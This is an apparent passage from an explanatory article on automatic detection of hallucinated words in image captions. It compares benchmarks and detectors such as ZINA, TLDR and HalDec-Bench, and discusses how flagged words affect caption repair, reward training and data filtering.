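The detectors were worst at finding errors in numbers and directions, such as saying that a person faces left when they face right. Wang and colleagues found that position errors were the most common natural errors in their captions, and that most models caught less than 15% of them. Misread text was the easiest type for most models, but the best recall on it was 0.40.

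Saito and colleagues tried several ways to improve the scores:

- Showing the detector the preceding sentences made little difference to GPT-5-mini. It lowered Llama-4's AUROC on one captioner's sentences from 77.2% to 73.5%, partly because Llama-4 then followed the answer format less reliably.
- Asking for reasons before the score raised Llama-4's AUROC on GPT-4o's captions from 67.5% to 71.1%, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 65.8% to 63.4%.
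- Averaging the scores of Llama-4 and GPT-5-mini gave 73.9% on GPT-4o's captions, 4.2 points better than GPT-5-mini alone. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions the average reached only 57.9%.

Combining models seems the most dependable of these methods, presumably because their mistakes differ. It helps least with the errors that are hardest to detect, because the average of two scores that carry almost no information is also nearly uninformative.

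### Marking the words when the error is certain

Detectors could be failing mainly because they don't realise that a caption is wrong. Saito and colleagues removed that difficulty in a separate test by giving four models a wrong sentence, telling them it contained an error and asking them to mark the error. A marked span counted as correct if its overlap with the annotators' span was at least 0.3. This is fairly lenient, since marking three words would pass if one of them was the whole error.

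Llama-4 with 400 billion parameters did best, but on average across six captioners and two image generators, only 24.2% of the spans it marked were correct. The figure was higher on GPT-4o's sentences (34.0%) than on ShareGPT's (28.2%), although GPT-4o's errors are harder to detect, so deciding that a sentence is wrong and finding the wrong words in it are evidently different skills.

The comparison between models suggests the same conclusion. In *AlignBench*, Qwen-2.5 was better than GPT-4o mini at judging sentences, with an average AUROC of 68.4% against 61.1%, but GPT-4o mini did better in the marking test, with 22.5% of its spans correct against 17.2%. Some of the failures probably reflect disputed boundaries, which would affect every model. The marking test did not include the strongest detectors, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.

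*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 could explain the errors in wrong sentences from HalDec-Bench and draw a box around the part of the image that showed each error. The explanations averaged 70 out of 100, but only 34.1% of the boxes overlapped the annotators' boxes by at least 0.3, and only 17.4% by at least 0.5. The score of 70 may be generous because GPT-5 also graded the explanations, but it could apparently describe many errors without being able to point to them.

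Gao and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 35,000 labelled examples, which improved its boxes much more than its explanations. The share of acceptable boxes at an overlap threshold of 0.3 rose from 15.1% to 42.6%, while the explanation score rose from 54 to 58.

### Natural errors can have shortcuts too

A detector can do well on natural errors without using the image, by relying on a word's position in the caption. In Chen and colleagues' October 2026 results, this shortcut worked better on older captioners. Position relative to the caption's length had an AUROC of 84.6% to 88.7% for the two LLaVA-1.5 models and InstructBLIP, compared with 72.7% to 77.8% for InternVL2, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. A detector that relies on position may therefore do well on natural captions from older models and worse on those from newer ones.

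The way researchers collect natural errors can also make them easier to detect. For their training set, Gao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score newly generated captions and sent only the low-scoring ones to annotators. This saved a lot of work, as only 7.3% of the resulting pairs turned out to be correct. But an error that GPT-5 mini missed was unlikely to enter the set. A test built this way would leave out many of the errors that detectors most need to improve on. Gao and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using HalDec-Bench's labels.

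The best recent results on natural errors come from detectors trained on errors of the same kind. In *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, Basak, De and Desarkar (2026) trained small vision-language models to list the wrong words in captions of drone photographs. They used 4,884 hand-labelled examples for training and another 1,232 for testing. In November 2026, their detectors reached an F1 of about 72% on the captions that contained errors.

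That 72% is far above any score in DetailVerifyBench, so current detectors can find many natural errors. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because Basak and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection, so their detectors could learn its typical mistakes and its annotators' habits. But the 72% is not inflated by correct answers of "none", because it covers only captions with errors.

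### Which kind of test should researchers use?

The main argument for planted errors is that the labels are exact and take little work. The program records each change it makes, so nobody has to decide whether "horse" or "rides" is wrong. Planting also adds examples of errors that are rare in the original captions. Gemini-3-Pro's captions had only one natural error about the camera and eight about the scene, too few to measure anything, while the planted version has 92 about the camera and 86 about the scene.

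Planting errors saves less than it seems to, because Wang and colleagues needed correct captions to plant them in. Annotators had to correct Gemini-3-Pro's mistakes first, and that work also produced the labels for the natural errors. At the rates they paid, checking all 1,000 captions cost about 15,000 yuan, or a little over 2,000 US dollars. After that, researchers can reuse the corrected captions to plant as many new errors as they like, which is the main advantage.

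Wang and colleagues also argue that planted errors are good enough for comparing models. The rank correlation between models' scores on the planted and natural sets was 0.856 for F1 and 0.947 for recall, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is strong evidence that models that do very badly on planted errors will also do badly on natural ones.

Performance on planted errors is a weaker guide to which of several good models is best. Among the seven models that scored 0.08 or more on natural errors, the rank correlation between planted and natural F1, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.37. Correlations usually shrink over a narrower range, and these models' natural scores differ by only a few hundredths. But people often use a test to choose between good models. HAT and HalDec-Bench also report detectors whose ranking changes when the errors are natural.

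A planted test is also a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.76 on planted errors but 0.16 on natural ones. A threshold chosen on planted errors could be just as misleading, because real captions have different errors and usually a different error rate.

Researchers can use planted errors to develop a detector, find its blind spots and discard weak candidates. To find out how many errors it will catch in practice, they need natural captions from the captioner it will check. Those captions have to be recent, because the errors change as captioners improve. Detectors improve too, so their scores become outdated. There seem to be no published DetailVerifyBench scores for models released since mid-2026. The score of 0.13 was the best among models tested as of April 2026, and newer models may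 do better.

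## What happens when flagged words are used to repair captions or train models?

A proofreader can dismiss a flag on a correct word in a few seconds, but a program that acts on the flag may replace the word with a wrong one. A detector that works well for proofreading can therefore be a bad choice for automatic repair.

Detectors A and B from the 100-caption example show where the choice changes. A misses 10 of the 40 wrong words and raises 30 false alarms, while B misses 28 and raises 3. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, the totals are

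A: 10m + 30f
B: 28m + 3f.

A catches 18 more errors but raises 27 more false alarms, so it is cheaper when 18m is more than 27f. The preference changes when a miss costs 27/18, or 1.5, times as much as a false alarm. Flagging nothing would cost 40m and flagging every word would cost 960f, which gives four ranges:

| Cost of a miss divided by cost of a false alarm | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Flag nothing |
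| 0.25 to 1.5 | Detector B |
| 1.5 to 93 | Detector A |
| Above 93 | Flag every word |

Suppose a proofreader needs five seconds to dismiss a false alarm, and a missed error takes a minute to fix later, 12 times as long. A's mistakes then take 750 seconds to deal with, and B's take 1,695. Suppose instead that a program deletes every flagged word, and that losing a correct word is as bad as keeping a wrong one. A's mistakes then do 40 units of harm, and B's do 31. Flagging nothing would also do 40 units of harm, so A's deletions would do as much harm as good.

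### How ZINA finds and replaces wrong words

*ZINA*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, treats detection as the first step of a repair. The system that Wada and colleagues built, also called ZINA, sorts errors into six types: objects, attributes, numbers, relations, misread text and "facts", which are wrong names of people or places. It works in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B lists the wrong words with their types, for example "three, number".
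2. An ordinary program finds each word in the caption and puts tags around it.
3. A second fine-tuned model, the reviewer, looks at the tagged word in its context and writes a replacement. If it judges the word correct, it returns it unchanged.

A program copies the rest of the caption, so those words can't change by accident. When GPT-4o had to copy and correct a caption in one step, it changed a correct "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine".

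Both of ZINA's models also take a human-written description of the image as input. Wada and colleagues argue that the image alone isn't enough for reliable detection. But the description makes the task much easier than checking a caption for an image nobody has described, and needing one limits where people could use the system.

The dataset, VisionHall, contains 6,854 descriptions, averaging 174 words, that twelve models wrote for 4,759 images. The 211 crowd workers mentioned earlier marked the wrong words. Wada and colleagues kept 400 samples for testing.

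They also made 20,000 artificial training samples from descriptions in which the annotators had found no errors. OpenAI's o3-mini inserted errors and linked those that depended on others. A program then removed random errors, along with any errors that depended on them, so one description could produce several different samples.

The table compares ZINA with general models. Detection F1 counts a detection as correct only if both the word and its error type are right. BERT-F1 is higher when the replacements are closer in meaning to those in the answer key. CLIP-S measures how well the whole edited description matches the image and the human description.

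| | Detection F1 | BERT-F1 | CLIP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 16.9 | 14.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.3 | 18.9 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, separate detector and reviewer | 35.2 | 34.1 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o without the image | 27.0 | 23.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 24.9 | 65.6 |
| ZINA | 45.2 | 44.0 | 66.1 |

GPT-4o did nearly as well without the image as with it, so most of its success must have come from comparing the two texts.

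Dividing the work helped Qwen2.5-VL a great deal even without training, as the fourth row shows. Training it to do everything in one step raised its detection F1 only from 21.3 to 24.0, according to *ZINA*'s supplement. GPT-4o gained 2.4 points from the division, but LLaVA-NeXT lost 6.3.

ZINA still misses many errors, and Wada and colleagues suspect that the reviewer is too cautious about flagging words. This caution is a weakness if a person will check the result, but some caution is useful when a program changes the text by itself.

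### How a false alarm spoils a correct caption

A program that replaces every flagged word can make a correct caption wrong. If the caption correctly says that the cyclists are approaching a pigeon and the detector flags "pigeon", the program has to replace it with another word, perhaps "crow".

How often this happens depends on both the detector and the program. Suppose the program repairs 80% of the wrong words that the detector flags. If it also made every flagged correct word wrong, using detector A would leave 46 wrong words in the 100 captions, up from 40, and using B would leave about 33. If it made only one in ten of the flagged correct words wrong, A would leave 19 and B about 31. A detector that flags many words is therefore safer to use with a program that can reject flags, as ZINA's reviewer can.

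ZINA's measures would hardly show the damage. BERT-F1 calculates precision by dividing the total similarity of the replacements by the number of flagged words, and recall by dividing it by the number of wrong words. If a detector flags all four wrong words in a caption and one correct word, and the reviewer repairs the four perfectly, precision is 80% and F1 is 89%. This assumes that the measure counts flags on correct words, which the published formula leaves unclear. Even if it does, the score is the same whether the reviewer changes the correct word "pigeon" to "bird", which is also true, or to "crow", which is false.

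CLIP-S responds only very weakly to the new text, because Wada and colleagues average it over the sentences of a description. In a ten-sentence description, a false word that lowers one sentence's score by five points lowers the average by half a point, which is about the size of ZINA's whole lead over GPT-4o. A good repair elsewhere would also cancel the loss, so a program that repaired two words and spoiled two could score the same as one that did nothing.

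Another possible safeguard is a limit on how much the text may change. *Medico* (2024), a system for correcting text, computes

preservation = 1 − (number of character edits / length of the original),

with a minimum of zero, and rejects corrections that score too low. This catches needless rewriting, but changing "pigeon" to "crow" takes five edits in a caption of 57 characters, so preservation is still 91%.

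The most direct measure is a count of statements that were correct before the repair and wrong after it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) includes such a count, though for text without images. In an audit of 160 claims, 15 had been correct until the checking model refuted them and the system rewrote them into errors. The system also repeatedly weakened some defensible claims until they passed the check, which is safer but gives the reader less information.

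### Repairs to captions of drone photographs

Basak and colleagues tested repair on their captions of drone photographs. They used a CHAIR metric, the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object, which was 47.9% for the original captions. GPT-5.2 then rewrote the captions without seeing the images. The percentage fell to 5.8% when the model was given the words that were actually wrong, and to 19.1% when it was given the words that their best detector had flagged. The detector's flags produced about two-thirds of the improvement that perfect flags did.

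Deleting objects tends to improve a caption's CHAIR score, because a caption that names fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. This probably explains why GPT-5.2 did worse with the image than without it (11.7% against 5.8%), even when it had the true error words. With the image, a model tends to name another object, which may also count as hallucinated, while without the image it often removes the word. One such repair deleted "truck" and left "a parked next to a tree", which CHAIR would not penalise.

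People also compared 100 original captions with versions repaired by a small Gemma-4 model. They judged 80 of the repaired captions to be less hallucinated than the originals and one to be more hallucinated. They rated 73 as more useful and four as less useful, so a repair can make a caption worse without adding a false statement.

The 80% figure is odd because only about 51% of the test captions contain a labelled error. A random sample from the whole test set could hardly produce it unless the annotators had missed many errors. The sample may have come mostly from captions the detector flagged, in which case we can infer little from it about correct captions. The best detector raised a false alarm in 9.3% of the 605 error-free captions (about 56), and Basak and colleagues don't report how many of these the repair made worse.

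### A reward for each token

Flags can also be used to train captioners. In a common method, a captioner writes several captions, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model usually gives the whole text one score, so the captioner doesn't learn which words lowered it. In *TLDR* (Token-Level Detective Reward), Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that scores every token.

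TLDR starts from a vision-language model, either PaliGemma-3B or Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and replaces the part that predicts the next token with a classifier that gives the probability that each token is correct. A token's reward is 1 if this probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The training labels came from errors deliberately added to correct captions. Llama-3.1-70B produced about 650,000 altered captions using eight kinds of edit, such as changing a count or swapping two colours. Comparing each altered caption with the original showed which tokens were wrong. Llama didn't see the images, and Wang and colleagues object that errors made this way are often implausible or easy to detect from the text alone.

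On planted errors of the same kind, TLDR labelled about 99% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of the tokens contained no error, so its average precision for wrong tokens is more informative. This was 41.3% with PaliGemma and 45.7% with Llama, compared with 19.7% for a prompted GPT-4o.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether token flags help models correct themselves. GPT-4V, Llama-3.2-90B and Qwen2-VL-7B each captioned 800 images, and TLDR flagged 60 of the 2,400 captions. The models tried to correct each of these 60 twice, once with the flagged words pointed out and once with only a general request to fix the errors. People compared the edited captions with the originals. The table gives totals for the three models.

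| | Captions edited | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With flagged words | 45 | 27 | 13 | 5 |
| Without flagged words | 30 | 8 | 17 | 5 |

Pointing out the flagged words more than tripled the number of improved captions without increasing the number that got worse. The model was also told that these words might be correct and that it could keep them, which may have limited the damage from false alarms. But five of the 45 edited captions still got worse, and these counts are small.

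The experiment covers only captions that TLDR flagged, and TLDR probably misses most natural errors. It flagged at least one token in 1.6% of GPT-4o's captions. HalDec-Bench's annotators found errors in 8.2% of GPT-4o's sentences, and those captions averaged more than six sentences each. The images differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Faster correction by people

Fu and colleagues also timed three annotators as they corrected machine-written captions from the PixelProse collection. All three worked about three times as fast with TLDR's marks, and the average time per caption fell from 110.7 seconds to 32.8.

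The study doesn't compare the quality of the corrections, although annotators did check one another's work. This matters because an editor who reads only the marked passages to save time would overlook the errors that TLDR missed. The marks saved 78 seconds per caption. If relying on them left one extra error in every five captions, editors would save about six and a half minutes for each extra error. That may be acceptable for a large training set but not for captions that blind readers depend on.

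### Effects on the captioner

Despite TLDR's name, Fu and colleagues did not use it as a reward in the training experiments they report. They found that training a model to spot wrong tokens also changed how it describes images. They tested this by restoring the original next-token predictor and applying only a fraction of the changes that training had made to the rest of the model.

Applying a quarter of the changes raised Llama-3.2-11B's score on a counting test from 55.0 to 67.5 and PaliGemma's from 69.2 to 71.7. Applying all of them lowered PaliGemma's score to 12.5. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to the training making correct tokens more likely and wrong ones less likely, but that alone does not explain why PaliGemma's score fell so far when the changes were applied in full.

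The share of PaliGemma's captions with a hallucination fell from 17.5% to 4.0% with a quarter of the changes. However, TLDR itself measured this, and a captioner trained on the same planted errors may avoid the errors TLDR flags but still make the ones it misses. The stronger Llama model's share fell only from 1.9% to 1.7%.

Systematic false alarms and misses both have lasting effects. If a detector regularly flags correct mentions of small objects, a captioner trained on its flags can learn to leave small objects out. If the detector never flags wrong directions, its flags give the captioner no training signal to correct them.

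*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-VL-32B with different rewards, using Gemini-3-Pro as the judge. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts.

In the alternative method, the judge compared the caption with a second one, checked each difference against the image and recorded what kind of error each caption had made. Each caption still received a single number as its reward, but omissions now counted as errors too. One way of combining the counts steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in omissions. Another, which rewarded the captioner for doing better than the second caption, kept omissions low and the captions long. A developer can therefore choose the balance between hallucinations and omissions. Gemini-3-Pro also graded the final captions, with help from descriptions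 written by people, so this test too may miss errors that the judge can't detect.

### Keeping only the best sentences

A developer who collects training data can discard doubtful sentences. Saito and colleagues had the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4 score every sentence in HalDec-Bench and kept the top 20%. Among GPT-4o's sentences, the share of wrong ones fell from 8.2% to 5.0%, although Llama-4's AUROC on them was only 67.8%.

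A weak detector can do this because filtering keeps only the sentences it ranks highest. Those sentences need only have fewer errors than average, even if the detector can't separate right from wrong among the other 80%. Discarding a correct sentence does little harm, because a captioner can always write more.

At these rates, most of the sentences the filter discards would be correct. HalDec-Bench has 12,790 labelled sentences from GPT-4o. The filter would keep about 2,560 of them, including 128 wrong ones, while a random fifth would include about 210 wrong ones. To achieve this reduction, the filter would discard about 9,300 correct sentences, or 91% of everything it discards.

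Those figures would be unacceptable to someone who has to keep the whole caption. GPT-4o's captions average 6.4 sentences, so the filter would typically leave one or two, which might refer to things introduced in a deleted sentence. Using the scores as warnings wouldn't help much either. If the scores of correct and wrong sentences followed two normal curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half the wrong sentences would also flag about a quarter of the correct ones, and only about 15% of the warnings would be right.

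Discarding captions can be worthwhile when the rest are used as training data. Saito and colleagues generated five million captions with Qwen-2 and used about one million of them to train CLIP further. They chose the million either at random or by Qwen3-VL's scores, then tested how often CLIP ranked the right match among its top five results.

| Right match in the first five, % | No further training | Random captions | Filtered captions |
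|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, finding the image for a text | 54.5 | 56.3 | 58.6 |
| COCO, finding the text for an image | 74.0 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| Flickr8k, finding the image for a text | 80.4 | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| Flickr8k, finding the text for an image | 90.2 | 93.6 | 93.0 |

Filtering helped in three of the four tests, but it can also change what the captions are about. Detectors tend to give high scores to general opening sentences, so a strict filter may remove many of the specific details a captioner most needs to learn. The remaining errors are the ones the detector rated most likely to be correct, so running the same detector again would not remove them.
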